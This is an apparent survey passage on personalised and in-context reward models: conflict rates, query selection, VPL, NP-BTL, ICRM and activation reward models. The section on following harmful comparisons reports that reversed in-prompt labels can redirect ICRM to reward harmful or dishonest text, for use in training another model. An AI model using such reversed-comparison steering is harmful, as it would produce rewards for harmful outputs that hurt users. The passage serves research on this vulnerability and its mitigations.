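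p(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ qⱼ(z).

Each client learns the weights wⱼ, so clients with similar preferences can count for more. An added loss pulls each z towards one of several prototype vectors and keeps the prototypes perpendicular. The method also limits the encoder's variance. With one language model, it randomly removes the base model's scores during training so that the prediction has to come from z.

GPT-4o judged the resulting responses against a baseline's. For helpfulness, federated VPL won 56% of comparisons for clients in its training data but 49% for new clients, close to a shared method's 47%. The new method won 65% for training clients and 63% for new ones. It is unclear how z produced these gains. The published formula adds f(z) to the base scores for options A and B, and for a fixed z this adjustment is the same for every pair. It can therefore favour the option labelled A or B, but it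 can't depend on the content of either.

### Collapse without a penalty

Even without the penalty, a decoder can learn to give z no weight if the text predicts most training choices or the encoder's early output is mostly noise. The encoder's output may then vary between users without affecting any reward. NP-BTL has no penalty, and its accuracy rose with more comparisons, so this failure didn't occur in its experiments.

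A model can also use the context but ignore the choices in it. Wang and colleagues tested this in reward models that read comparisons in their prompt and have no penalty on a user representation. They reversed some of the choices and kept the text the same. To avoid unrealistic opposite users, they kept only reversals that still matched at least one simulated user and for which every matching user would make the opposite target choice. Only 14% of the predictions that had been correct changed.

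Even so, adding context had raised the smaller model's training accuracy on the two-type data from 48% to 97%, although test accuracy was only 53%. The model had probably memorised the training examples. Each context contained four of 100 possible pairs, which gives about 3.9 million combinations, so the pairs alone could identify almost every training example. The model could then recall the answer without learning what the user preferred.

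### Exchanging users' comparisons

The exchanged-context check tests the encoder and decoder together by giving the model another user's comparisons and measuring the loss of accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the model isn't using information specific to the user. But a large drop can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because another user's comparisons can make the model less accurate than it would be with no comparisons.

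Suppose two equally common types of user disagree on every pair. A perfect conditional model scores 100% when given the right user's comparisons and 0% when given comparisons from the opposite type. Swapping the comparisons lowers accuracy by 100 points, but the model is only 50 points more accurate than a shared reward, which scores 50%.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) measured this difference in a news-categorisation task where a model received six articles from a user's history. The task involves no reward model, but the same check applies.

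| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Synthetic, matched on topic and category | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with history | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, but the model with the correct history scored only 2.3 points higher than one trained without histories. Hiding the history at test time lowered the score by 4.8 points, which overstates the benefit of the history because the model had learned to depend on it. A matched synthetic history, assembled from other users' articles, lowered the score by only 0.9 points, so most of the 10.1-point drop came from differences in content.

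Reward models allow a cleaner check if several users have answered the same questions, because a researcher can swap only the users' choices and keep the prompts and responses fixed. This removes differences in topic. The comparison should still include a model trained without context and users who weren't in the training data. In a separate experiment by Romanova and colleagues, the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's fell from 3.2 points for users seen in training to 0.65 for new ones, with an uncertainty range that included zero. They also trained a model with each user always paired with the same other person's history, and it reached 78.9%. A history seen in training can therefore partly serve to identify the user, even if it belongs to someone else.

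## Which comparisons identify a user, and how many are needed

If every user would make the same choice in a comparison, even a perfect encoder can't extract any information about the individual user from it. Many comparisons are like this, so the number a model needs depends largely on how often users disagree.

### Conflicting pairs

Kobalczyk and colleagues call two responses a conflicting pair if two reward functions rank them in opposite orders. The conflict rate, c, is the proportion of pairs that conflict.

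Suppose one type of user always picks the more helpful response and another always picks the more honest one. Response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, while B scores 3 and 4. Choosing A shows that the user is the helpfulness type. But if A scores 5 and 4 and B scores 3 and 2, both types choose A. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the types by the ratio of the probabilities that each would make the observed choice. Both types are certain to choose A from the second pair, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many such comparisons the user makes.

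If two types of user never make mistakes, only pairs on which they disagree can separate them. When users are less consistent, other pairs can help a little. For example, if one type picks A over B 90% of the time and the other 60%, both prefer A, but a choice of B multiplies the odds that the user is the second type rather than the first by four.

Pairs on which user types disagree can be rare in ordinary data. To build their UltraFeedback dataset with two user types, Poddar and colleagues started with 64,000 pairs and removed those on which the types agreed or were undecided, leaving about 4,000 (6%). For Pets, their contexts contain only comparisons between dogs and cats, the one choice on which the two types disagree. This filtering makes it easier to test whether a model can adapt, but a real user's comparisons would contain many more uninformative pairs.

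### The error after one comparison

Helpful answers are often honest too, so the two criteria conflict less often than if they were unrelated. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculated how well the best possible classifier could identify a user from one comparison. They assumed that each response has a helpfulness score and an honesty score, both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. Half of the users always choose by helpfulness and half by honesty.

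The user's choice identifies their type with certainty when the two types rank the pair differently. Otherwise, the types remain equally likely and the classifier is wrong half the time. Its overall error rate is therefore half the probability that the two types agree.

Let X₀ be the difference in helpfulness between two random responses and X₁ the difference in honesty. The types agree when X₀ and X₁ have the same sign. These differences also have correlation ρ, so X₁ can be written as

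X₁ = ρX₀ + √(1 − ρ²) · V,

where V is independent of X₀ and has the same variance. The point (X₀, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The condition X₀ > 0 covers half of these directions, and so does X₁ > 0. The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ), out of a full circle of 2π. Both differences are therefore positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), and both are negative with the same probability. Adding these gives the probability of agreement, and halving the sum gives

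error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

| Correlation ρ | Conflict rate | Error after one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 75% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues then trained four NP-BTL models on simulated data, each with a different correlation (−1, −0.7, 0 or 0.7), and tested each model at a range of correlations with one context comparison. All four had error rates close to the best possible, but models trained at higher correlations had higher error.

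### The error after several comparisons

The arcsine formula covers only one comparison, but it is easy to extend. A classifier has to guess only if none of the user's comparisons conflict. With N independent comparisons, this happens with probability (1 − c)ᴺ, so

error = (1 − c)ᴺ / 2.

| Conflict rate | Error after 1 | Error after 5 | Error after 10 | Comparisons for an error of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
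| 50% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.05% | 4 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 12% | 2.8% | 9 |
| 10% | 45% | 30% | 17% | 22 |
| 5% | 47.5% | 39% | 30% | 45 |

At the 6% rate in the unfiltered UltraFeedback pairs, the eight comparisons that VPL received would leave an error of about 30%, even with a perfect encoder.

Failing to identify users lowers average accuracy less when conflicts are rare. If the two types conflict on 5% of pairs, misidentifying users 30% of the time lowers accuracy on random pairs by only 1.5 percentage points, but accuracy on the conflicting pairs is 70%. Accuracy on random pairs can also understate the harm because a language model trained on the wrong type's rewards may produce more responses of the kind that users disagree about.

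Distinguishing more than two types of user takes more than one comparison, because each comparison has two possible answers and N comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᴺ types. Poddar and colleagues tested a robot on users who ranked five places to put a bowl. There are 120 possible rankings, so identifying a user's ranking takes at least seven comparisons. The robot needs only the user's favourite place, which four comparisons can identify if the winner of each goes into the next.

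### NP-BTL's results with fewer conflicts

In NP-BTL's synthetic task, where the model needed more comparisons than an exact Bayesian predictor, the two user types disagree on half of all pairs. They always disagree when both numbers are in the upper half of the range (a quarter of pairs), and they disagree half the time when one number is in each half (half of pairs).

These figures assume that the options run from 0 to 1, as the paper's main text states. Its appendix says −1 to 1. Under that range, only 12.5% of pairs would conflict, and a model could predict about 94% of choices without any comparisons. NP-BTL's accuracy of 75.2% with no comparisons fits the range in the main text.

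Kobalczyk and colleagues also trained three NP-BTL models on UltraFeedback, with conflict rates of 50%, 75% and 100% in both the context and the target comparisons. They tested the models only on conflicting target pairs, while varying the conflict rate in the test contexts. All three models became less accurate as fewer context pairs conflicted. The model trained at 50% did much worse than the other two, so conflicting pairs matter in training as well as in a new user's context.

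A simple calculation shows how quickly the training signal weakens. With two equally common types who never make mistakes, context can lower the loss only if the target pair conflicts and at least one context pair does too. The largest possible reduction in average loss is

c · ln 2 · (1 − (1 − c)ᴺ).

With five context comparisons, using the context perfectly instead of ignoring it lowers the loss by 0.69 at a conflict rate of 100%, 0.34 at 50% and 0.008 at 5%. At 5%, the difference is so small that training provides little signal for improving the encoder. Adding more users with the same conflict rate would reduce the noise in this signal but wouldn't make the signal larger.

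### Users who make mistakes

If people sometimes choose against their preferences, a single choice on a conflicting pair no longer settles a user's type. If they do so 10% of the time, each such choice multiplies the odds in favour of the type that prefers the chosen option by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If they do so 25% of the time, it multiplies them by 0.75/0.25, or 3.

Starting from even odds, reaching 95% certainty about a user's type takes two more choices for one type than for the other if users make mistakes 10% of the time, and three more if they make mistakes 25% of the time. On average, this requires about 2.4 comparisons on which the two types disagree at the 10% error rate and 5.6 at the 25% rate, compared with one for users who never make mistakes. If the types disagree on a quarter of pairs, the average number of random comparisons needed is about 10 at the 10% rate, 22 at the 25% rate,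 and 4 for users who never make mistakes.

In the test of VPL with reversed context answers described earlier, Poddar and colleagues also found that longer contexts made the model more accurate, even when more of the answers were reversed. A majority vote illustrates why. If every pair conflicts, each answer has a 25% chance of being reversed and ties are broken at random, the vote identifies the right type 75% of the time with two answers, 84% with four and 93% with eight. If the chance of reversal is 50%, adding answers doesn't help.

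This test covers random mistakes. A user who tends to pick whichever response appears first makes systematic mistakes, which more answers won't correct unless the system randomises the order.

### Choosing informative questions

If most random pairs reveal little, a system can choose which pairs to show a new user, for example by picking the pair whose answer is expected to give the most information about z. The expected information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of each user type's prediction. Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is, from 0 bits if it is certain to 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. The table shows the result for two equally common types.

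| Pair | First type picks A | Second type picks A | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A equally | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Both indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Both prefer A, but to different degrees | 90% | 60% | 0.09 bits |
| Conflicting | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

Asking the question with the most uncertain answer may not help identify the user. When users of every type are indifferent between two options, the system can't predict at all which one a user will choose, but the choice gives no information about the user's type.

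VPL chooses a whole set of questions at once. Poddar and colleagues draw random sets of two to eight pairs, run the encoder on every possible combination of answers (256 for eight pairs), and keep the set with the largest expected information about z. To simplify the calculation, they treat all combinations as equally likely, including those no real user would give. The search runs once after training, and the system can then ask every new user the same questions.

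In Poddar and colleagues' simulated control tasks, policies did as well with chosen questions as with twice as many random ones. Their appendix reports a larger reduction, with about two chosen questions matching about eight random ones. They suggest using the method for language models but didn't test it there. The method relies on the encoder's variance, which may be unreliable in their UltraFeedback model because they trained it without a KL penalty.

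Choosing each question after seeing the previous answer can reduce the number of comparisons needed even further. Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of w and honesty a weight of 1 − w. If one response is more helpful by a points and the other more honest by b points, the user chooses the more helpful one when w is greater than b/(a + b), so each answer shows whether w is above or below a threshold. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, ten questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width. Ten questions with random thresholds leave about a sixth of the original width on average. This assumes that the user makes no mistakes and that the system can find a pair of responses for every threshold it needs.

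Kobalczyk and colleagues trained NP-BTL on users with such mixed preferences, and its accuracy rose with more comparisons across the whole range of weights. But they chose the comparisons at random and left active selection to future work.

### Query selection for language models

Shenfeld and colleagues choose questions adaptively in PReF, their method that represents a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards. For each candidate pair, let φ be the list of differences between the two responses' shared rewards. PReF measures its uncertainty about the pair as

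√(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ),

where the matrix H adds up the information from the user's earlier answers. Suppose the shared rewards are length and formality, and the user has answered four questions about length and none about formality. With a starting value of 1 for each in H and weights still near zero, the uncertainty is 0.71 for a new question about length and 1 for one about formality, so PReF asks about formality. It can also generate two responses that differ in the most uncertain direction instead of searching for a suitable pair.

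With simulated users, 15 chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a separate test, extra comparisons helped PReF more than VPL. PReF's score rose from 77% with five answers to 83% with ten and 85% with 20, while VPL's rose from 78% with five to 80% with ten and stayed at 80% with 20.

The most informative pairs are usually those with a moderate difference between the responses. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends pairs with moderate reward differences for training a shared reward model, and the same reasoning applies to a user's weights. If a user's weight on some quality is 1 and two responses differ by x in that quality, the comparison gives x² · p(1 − p) units of information about the weight, where p = σ(x). This is 0.20 at x = 1, 0.42 at x = 2 and 0.02 at x = 8. Small differences give little information because the weight barely affects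 the user's choice, and very large ones give little because the choice is predictable.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection for shared preference training under equal labelling budgets, and notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when models have strong pretrained knowledge. A pair on which everyone agrees can still help train a shared reward model to predict what people like, but it gives little information about how a new user differs from others. Careful selection should therefore help more with personalisation, although how much depends on the conflict rate.

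### Finding a good response without identifying the user

A system that only needs to answer one prompt well doesn't have to distinguish users who would want the same answer. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses this narrower goal in UserAlign, which generates 20 to 40 candidate responses to a prompt, then asks the user to compare pairs of them.

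UserAlign keeps a set of preference vectors that could describe the user. In each round, the user compares the response that is best under the current estimate with the response that could beat it by the most under any vector still in the set. UserAlign stops when this possible advantage is small enough.

UserAlign narrows the set quickly by assuming that each answer is correct and removing every vector that disagrees with it. The theoretical version allows for mistakes and guarantees a nearly best response with high probability, but it removes vectors very slowly because it keeps every vector whose loss is within a margin of the lowest loss. In the paper's two-dimensional example, this margin is above 37 after ten answers, but a vector's loss can be at most about 30 by then, so no vector has been ruled out.

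In the faster version, one mistaken answer can permanently remove the user's true preference vector. If later answers rule out every remaining vector, UserAlign uses the one that best fits the answers. It also starts over with each prompt and doesn't learn from other users, so a conditional reward model could require fewer comparisons from someone who sends many prompts.

### Deciding when to stop

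*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL to infer people's values from survey answers. It chooses the question that should give the most information about the answers it has to predict, rather than about z itself, so it avoids asking about parts of z that don't affect those predictions. It stops asking questions when the best remaining one offers less than a set fraction of the information that the best first question did.

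Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, measuring how much of the accuracy gain from a person's full set of answers it could achieve with fewer questions. One question gave 43.5% of the gain and two gave 70.1%. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions, with about 94% of the gain. Computerised adaptive testing, a standard method that places each person on a single scale, achieved at most 42% of the gain with its own stopping rule.

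On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA asked roughly a quarter of the 33 available questions and got 62.5% of the gain, similar to adaptive testing. These figures don't directly show how many response comparisons a reward model needs. Survey answers about religion, morality and politics are often closely related, so one answer can help predict many others.

Food2D is closer to reward modelling, because simulated users compare pairs of responses about food. Their preferences depend on how spicy and how vegetarian each response is, but they choose so inconsistently that even a model of their exact tastes would predict only about 66% of choices. VISTA achieved 58% of the possible gain with one comparison, 66% with two and 91% with 20. Adaptive testing achieved 47%, 50% and 74%. VISTA's stopping rule ended the questioning after 14.7 comparisons on average, so even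 two simple tastes took many comparisons to learn when users were this inconsistent.

It isn't clear how much of VISTA's advantage comes from better questions. Xu and colleagues argue that the questions must be responsible because all the systems are equally accurate before any are asked. But each system has its own way of turning answers into predictions, and a system that does this better would become more accurate than the others even with the same questions. Giving every system's questions to the same predictor would separate the two effects.

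*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) separates these parts. Its method, CAPE, first learns from other users how preferences go together, then updates its beliefs about a new user after each answer. It asks a fixed number of questions and passes what it has learned to any language model, without retraining. If people who want brief answers also tend to want informal ones, a question about length also gives some information about tone. But a user who breaks the pattern may need extra questions, which a system that stops early may never ask.

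## Putting the comparisons in the language model's prompt

A transformer can avoid the bottleneck of a pooled encoder by taking the comparisons and the candidate response as a single input. Its attention layers let each part of the response use whichever comparisons are relevant. But the input is longer, and the predictions may depend on the order of the comparisons.

The comparisons can go in as embeddings or as text.

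### Group Preference Optimization

Zhao and colleagues used embeddings in Group Preference Optimization (GPO), their 2023 method for predicting groups' survey answers. A frozen language model embeds each question together with one possible answer. This embedding and the share of the group that picked the answer form one input token for a small six-layer transformer. Tokens for the target answers have a 0 in place of the share, which the transformer predicts. In training, the transformer receives 10 to 100 data points from one group as context and predicts the shares for the group's other data points.

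GPO has no positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is in the input. Without them, a transformer normally couldn't match answers with their shares, so GPO puts each answer and its share in the same token. Context tokens can attend to one another, while targets can attend only to the context. Shuffling the context or adding another target therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

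This design scored higher than a standard transformer with positional encodings, in which each token attends only to earlier ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the group's answers, GPO scored 0.80, 0.82 and 0.80 in three splits of the groups, while the standard transformer scored 0.78, 0.78 and 0.77. But the standard transformer also let each prediction depend on the previous ones, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of order alone.

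The main experiments used surveys of 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, with 15 or 20 context examples. GPO beat the strongest alternative by an average of 7.1% on the American data and 8.4% on the international data. One alternative, a language model fine-tuned over many groups to read the same examples as text, took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. A language model without this fine-tuning matched the groups' opinions less well with the examples in its prompt than with no examples, so it needed training to infer a group's opinions from them.

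GPO also predicted individuals' answers better than the other methods after seeing 12 of each person's 30 answers. These tests all used multiple-choice opinion questions, and the group data gave the model the exact share of the group that chose each answer, which is more informative than a choice between two responses. Zhao and colleagues described a version for pairwise choices but didn't test it. Ryan and colleagues later tested it in the benchmark where VPL usually did better.

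### What text in the prompt costs

Text preserves details that a frozen embedding may lose, such as whether the chosen response cites a source, but it takes up far more tokens. If each comparison has a 50-token prompt and two 200-token responses, 16 comparisons take 7,200 tokens. A model with a limit of 16,384 tokens could fit at most 35 comparisons along with a candidate response.

If the comparisons come first in the prompt, the system can store the intermediate results and reuse them for every candidate. But a model with a few billion parameters typically stores tens of thousands of numbers per token, so 7,200 tokens take hundreds of millions of numbers, whereas NP-BTL stores 256 numbers per user. Every token of a new response also has to attend to all the stored tokens.

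The order of the comparisons can affect the result in two ways. Positional encodings make a comparison's representation depend on its position in the prompt. In most language models, tokens also cannot attend to later tokens, so the model processes each comparison using only the ones before it as context. Removing the positional encodings would therefore not be enough to make the result independent of order.

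Averaging the scores over every order of the comparisons would remove the effect of order, but eight comparisons have 40,320 orders. Averaging over a few random orders is practical and reduces the effect without eliminating it. Shuffling the comparisons during training should also help, but isn't guaranteed to. The direct test is to shuffle one user's comparisons, keep everything else fixed and count how many predictions change.

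### Two scores for each response

Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM) gives the comparisons to a language model as text. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to read a list of comparisons, followed by a new prompt and one response to it. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The input contains no instructions, so the model has to infer from the comparisons how to judge the new response.

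ICRM gives each response two scores, a utility u and a confidence s. For responses A and B, it computes

μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1,

where softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), which is always positive. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The second measures how sure the model is of the probability that the first one gives.

Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, which ICRM uses for the unknown probability P that the standard favours A. Its parameters are a = μτ and b = (1 − μ)τ. The mean is μ, and the distribution gets narrower as τ grows. If A's utility is 1.39 higher than B's, for example, μ is 0.8. The distribution is then Beta(4, 1) when τ = 5, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and Beta(40, 10) when τ = 50, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

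Unlike VPL's distribution, which describes the user, ICRM's describes only one pair of responses. It can therefore represent uncertainty about a single prediction, but not how errors on different pairs are correlated.

### The loss and its optimum

Let A be the response that the training data records as chosen, N the number of comparisons in the prompt and λ the penalty weight. The loss is

L = −E[log P] + (λ/N) · KL( Beta(a, b) ‖ Beta(1, 1) ).

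The first term is the usual prediction loss, averaged over the Beta distribution. On its own, it is lowest when the model is certain that A wins. The second term penalises distance from Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution over P. Dividing by N weakens this penalty as the number of comparisons grows.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for one recorded choice, the loss has a single lowest point, at

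a = 1 + N/λ and b = 1.

Under Bayes' rule, a uniform prior becomes Beta(1 + k, 1) after A wins k comparisons out of k. The loss therefore treats one recorded choice as if it were N/λ identical ones. Hong and colleagues set λ = 0.1 in their main experiments, so one choice counts as 10 when N = 1 and as 160 when N = 16.

| Comparisons in the prompt | Best distribution | Best μ | Best τ |
|---|---|---|---|
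| 1 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.917 | 12 |
| 16 | Beta(161, 1) | 0.994 | 162 |

The penalty stops the model from becoming completely certain, but the optimum depends only on the number of comparisons in the prompt, not on how informative they are. Sixteen comparisons that every user would answer alike have the same optimum as sixteen that identify the user's standard exactly.

That result is for a single choice, but the network is trained on similar prompts in which either response may win. Suppose A wins a fraction f of the time. Averaging the loss over both outcomes moves the optimum to a = 1 + fN/λ and b = 1 + (1 − f)N/λ. If 16 comparisons give no clue about the choice, f is 0.5 and the best distribution is Beta(81, 81). Its mean is correctly 0.5, but τ is still 162. At the optimum, τ reflects only the number of comparisons, so only μ can reflect how informative they are.

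### ICRM's accuracy and calibration

Hong and colleagues tested ICRM on RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs about chat, safety, code and mathematics. The comparisons in the prompt came from the same domain as the pair to be judged. The table gives average accuracy for ICRM and for a static reward model that received the same comparisons but was not trained to use them.

| Comparisons in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
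|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM | not reported | 60.5% | 65.7% | 67.6% | 70.8% |
| Static reward model | 70.2% | 69.6% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |

ICRM's accuracy rose ten points between 1 and 64 comparisons, although its training prompts never had more than 16. The static model got slightly worse over the same range, which supports the lesson from GPO that a model must learn to use examples. But with 64 labelled examples from the benchmark's own domains, ICRM was only 0.6 points more accurate than the static model with no examples, and its results varied by about a point between runs. ICRM offers little advantage when everyone shares the usual standard, so its value has to come from cases where the standard changes.

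With one comparison in the prompt, ICRM's accuracy on safety had a standard deviation of 15 points across four runs. Order can't explain this variation because there was only one comparison, so some comparisons are probably much more useful than others. With more comparisons, the variation could come from which comparisons are used or from their order. Hong and colleagues don't report a test that changes only the order.

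Another experiment tested whether ICRM could follow a mixed standard. The researchers reversed between 0% and 100% of the labels in the prompt, then measured how often the model chose the reversed answer on new pairs about moral dilemmas. They called the model well calibrated if the two percentages matched. The average gap was 9.9 points with 8 comparisons in the prompt and 7.6 with 64, smaller than for a language model of the same size that simply judged the pairs.

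A smaller gap may not always be better. If 70% of one person's choices point one way, the other 30% may be mistakes, in which case the best prediction for every new pair is the majority's direction. A model that always followed the majority would have an average gap of about 18 points, because its predictions would switch abruptly at 50% instead of changing gradually. The measure suits a standard that really is a mixture, such as one that combines several people's views.

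The penalty turned out to be the important part of the method. Hong and colleagues trained four versions on the same data and tested each version's calibration on pairs about safety.

| Version | Average gap, 4 comparisons | Average gap, 32 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss, comparisons in the prompt | 25 points | 26 points |
| ICRM without the penalty | 28 points | 25 points |
| ICRM with a fixed penalty | 20 points | 14 points |
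| ICRM with the penalty divided by N | 24 points | 10 points |

Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with a Beta distribution made little difference by itself. Dividing the penalty by N helped when there were 32 comparisons, but the fixed penalty did better when there were four. In VPL, a similar penalty can contribute to posterior collapse. ICRM has no user representation to penalise, and its penalty acts on overconfident predictions.

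The same versions were also tested on two kinds of safety prompt: harmless ones that a model should answer and harmful ones that it should refuse. As the share of comparisons favouring an answer rose, ICRM became more accurate on the harmless prompts and less accurate on the harmful ones. Changing the mix of comparisons in the prompt can therefore move one trained model gradually between caution and helpfulness.

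### A reward for mathematical reasoning

Hong and colleagues also used ICRM with the GRPO algorithm to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. The prompt contained eight comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions to other problems. They compared ICRM with a static reward model and with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer.

| Reward used in training | Best accuracy on MATH500 |
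|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 37.2% |
| Verifier | 50.4% |
| Static reward model | 51.4% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

ICRM's lead on MATH500 is 12 of 500 problems over the static model and 17 over the verifier. These gaps could be due to chance, and the version with the larger penalty had no lead. Still, the experiment shows that eight examples can specify a standard well enough to train a policy, which is more than most tests of conditional reward models have shown.

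The reward in this experiment was softplus(s) · u, so greater confidence raised the reward of a response with positive utility. Hong and colleagues describe this as a heuristic. The ranking it produces can depend on the zero point of u, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose response A has a utility of 2 and a confidence weight of 1, while B has a utility of 1 and a weight of 3. The model predicts that A is preferred, but B gets the higher reward, 3 against 2. Subtracting 10 from both utilities changes no predicted choice, but the rewards become −8 for A and −27 for B, so A ranks higher. At the loss's theoretical optimum, every response to a given prompt has the same confidence, so confidence doesn't affect the ranking.

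### Following harmful comparisons

Hong and colleagues tested ICRM on two datasets of response pairs about safety, honesty and helpfulness, with every label in the prompt reversed so that the comparisons favoured the more harmful or dishonest response. ICRM agreed with the reversed labels more often as comparisons were added, on up to 89% of new pairs.

This is surprising because they trained it on a single preference dataset, Skywork-Preferences-v0.2, which they assumed to reflect a consistent standard, and they don't describe reversing any labels in training. NP-BTL and VPL, by contrast, train on users who disagree, which encourages the network to use the context. The ability to follow a reversed standard may come mainly from the pretrained language model, which can already pick up patterns from examples in its prompt.

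It may also depend on how obvious the pattern is. In the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, reward models with four comparisons in their prompts rarely responded to reversed choices. ICRM had up to 64 examples of a familiar distinction, harmful versus harmless. Its success there doesn't show that it could learn one person's unusual mixture of tastes, and none of its experiments grouped comparisons by person.

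The result matters for safety because whoever writes the comparisons can control the standard the model applies. Someone could use a few dozen reversed examples to turn ICRM into a reward for harmful text, without access to its weights, and then train another model on that reward. A static reward model is harder to redirect. A developer can't simply train the behaviour away, because the model is meant to follow unfamiliar standards. Hong and colleagues recommend restricting access to unsafe comparisons, monitoring for misuse and keeping safety filters active whatever standard the model infers. The filters matter most if the comparisons come from users, since a system can't always tell an unusual preference from a malicious one.

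### Whether choices alone are enough

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that a transformer needs more than choices to adapt to an unfamiliar user. They represent each comparison by the difference between its two responses' features and a label of +1 or −1. A single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that is easier to analyse, then predicts a new choice with

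σ( (1/N) Σⱼ labelⱼ · dⱼᵀ U d ).

Here dⱼ is the feature difference in comparison j, d is the feature difference in the new pair, and U is a matrix learned in training. Each earlier choice acts as a vote and gets more weight when its pair resembles the new one.

The average label levels off as preferences get stronger. Suppose each comparison changes one feature by one unit. A user whose weight on that feature is 1 has an average label of 0.46, and a user whose weight is 4 has an average of 0.96. The second preference is four times as strong, but its average label is only about twice as large. If U is set to give the correct weight for the first user, the estimate for the second is 2.1 instead of 4.

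With two features, this can reverse a prediction. A user with weights of 4 and 1 prefers a response that is 1 unit better on the first feature and 3 units worse on the second, because 4 − 3 is positive. The layer estimates the weights as 2.1 and 1, so it predicts the opposite. More comparisons don't help, since the average label has already converged. Sun and colleagues prove that no single matrix avoids such errors for every possible user.

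They call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers, but their proof covers only the single linear layer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often someone chooses one option over another depends on how strongly they prefer it, so ordinary logistic regression can recover the weights from enough comparisons. A deeper network could in principle do the same.

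The remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model, where strong preferences lead to quick choices, the average label divided by the average response time is exactly proportional to the reward difference. For a difference of 1, the average label is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, which gives a ratio of 2. For a difference of 4, they are 0.96 and 0.12, which gives a ratio of 8. The levelling-off of the average label cancels in the ratio, so a linear layer is enough.

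Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with both the linear layer and GPT-2, a full transformer. The new users came either from the training population or from a different one.

| Model and input | Familiar population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear attention, with response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
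| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

GPT-2 lost more accuracy on new users than the linear layer did, although it can represent far more functions. This suggests that GPT-2 overfit the training users, rather than that the choices lacked the necessary information. Adding response times improved accuracy on new users for both models but slightly reduced it on familiar users.

They also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 earlier choices in the prompt, GPT-2 predicted 63.1% of new participants' choices without response times and 70.5% with them. The input already included each person's own ratings of the foods, so the model had to learn how people combine their ratings rather than which foods they like.

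Applying this to a chatbot's responses would be harder. The theory averages choices and response times over many people who share the same preferences and answer the same questions. When one person answers each question once, the error doesn't vanish. Response time would also include reading time, so a long response could make a preference look weak. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

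### Replacing the examples with activations

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) gets information from examples into a language model without keeping the examples in the prompt. The method runs labelled examples of one standard through the model separately, each with a question about which response is better or whether a response meets the standard. It records each attention head's output at the last token and averages that output over the examples. It then uses labelled examples to search for the heads that matter most for this standard.

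To score a new response, the method asks the model whether the response meets the standard, replaces the selected heads' outputs with the stored averages, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The prompt stays short, and the order of the examples can't affect their average. But the averages are a fixed-size summary, so the method has the same bottleneck as a pooled encoder.

On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% with no examples and 74.6% with eight in its prompt. The activation method raised accuracy to 76.1% with twelve examples and 77.2% with up to 130 per category, so twelve examples gave most of the gain. With another model of the same size, eight examples in the prompt lowered accuracy from 57.9% to 50.7%, while the activation method raised it to 68.8%.

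PreferenceHack is a new test in which the wrong answer has been made more attractive. When the wrong answers were lengthened, the first model chose correctly 1.4% of the time without examples, 8.7% with eight in the prompt and 78.4% with 80 summarised as activations. GPT-4o scored 3.9% without examples. The comparison favours the activation method, which had ten times as many examples as the prompted model. Because the lengthened answer was always the wrong one, a model could score well by learning to prefer short answers without checking any facts. Adding pairs in which the correct answer is longer would test whether this happened.

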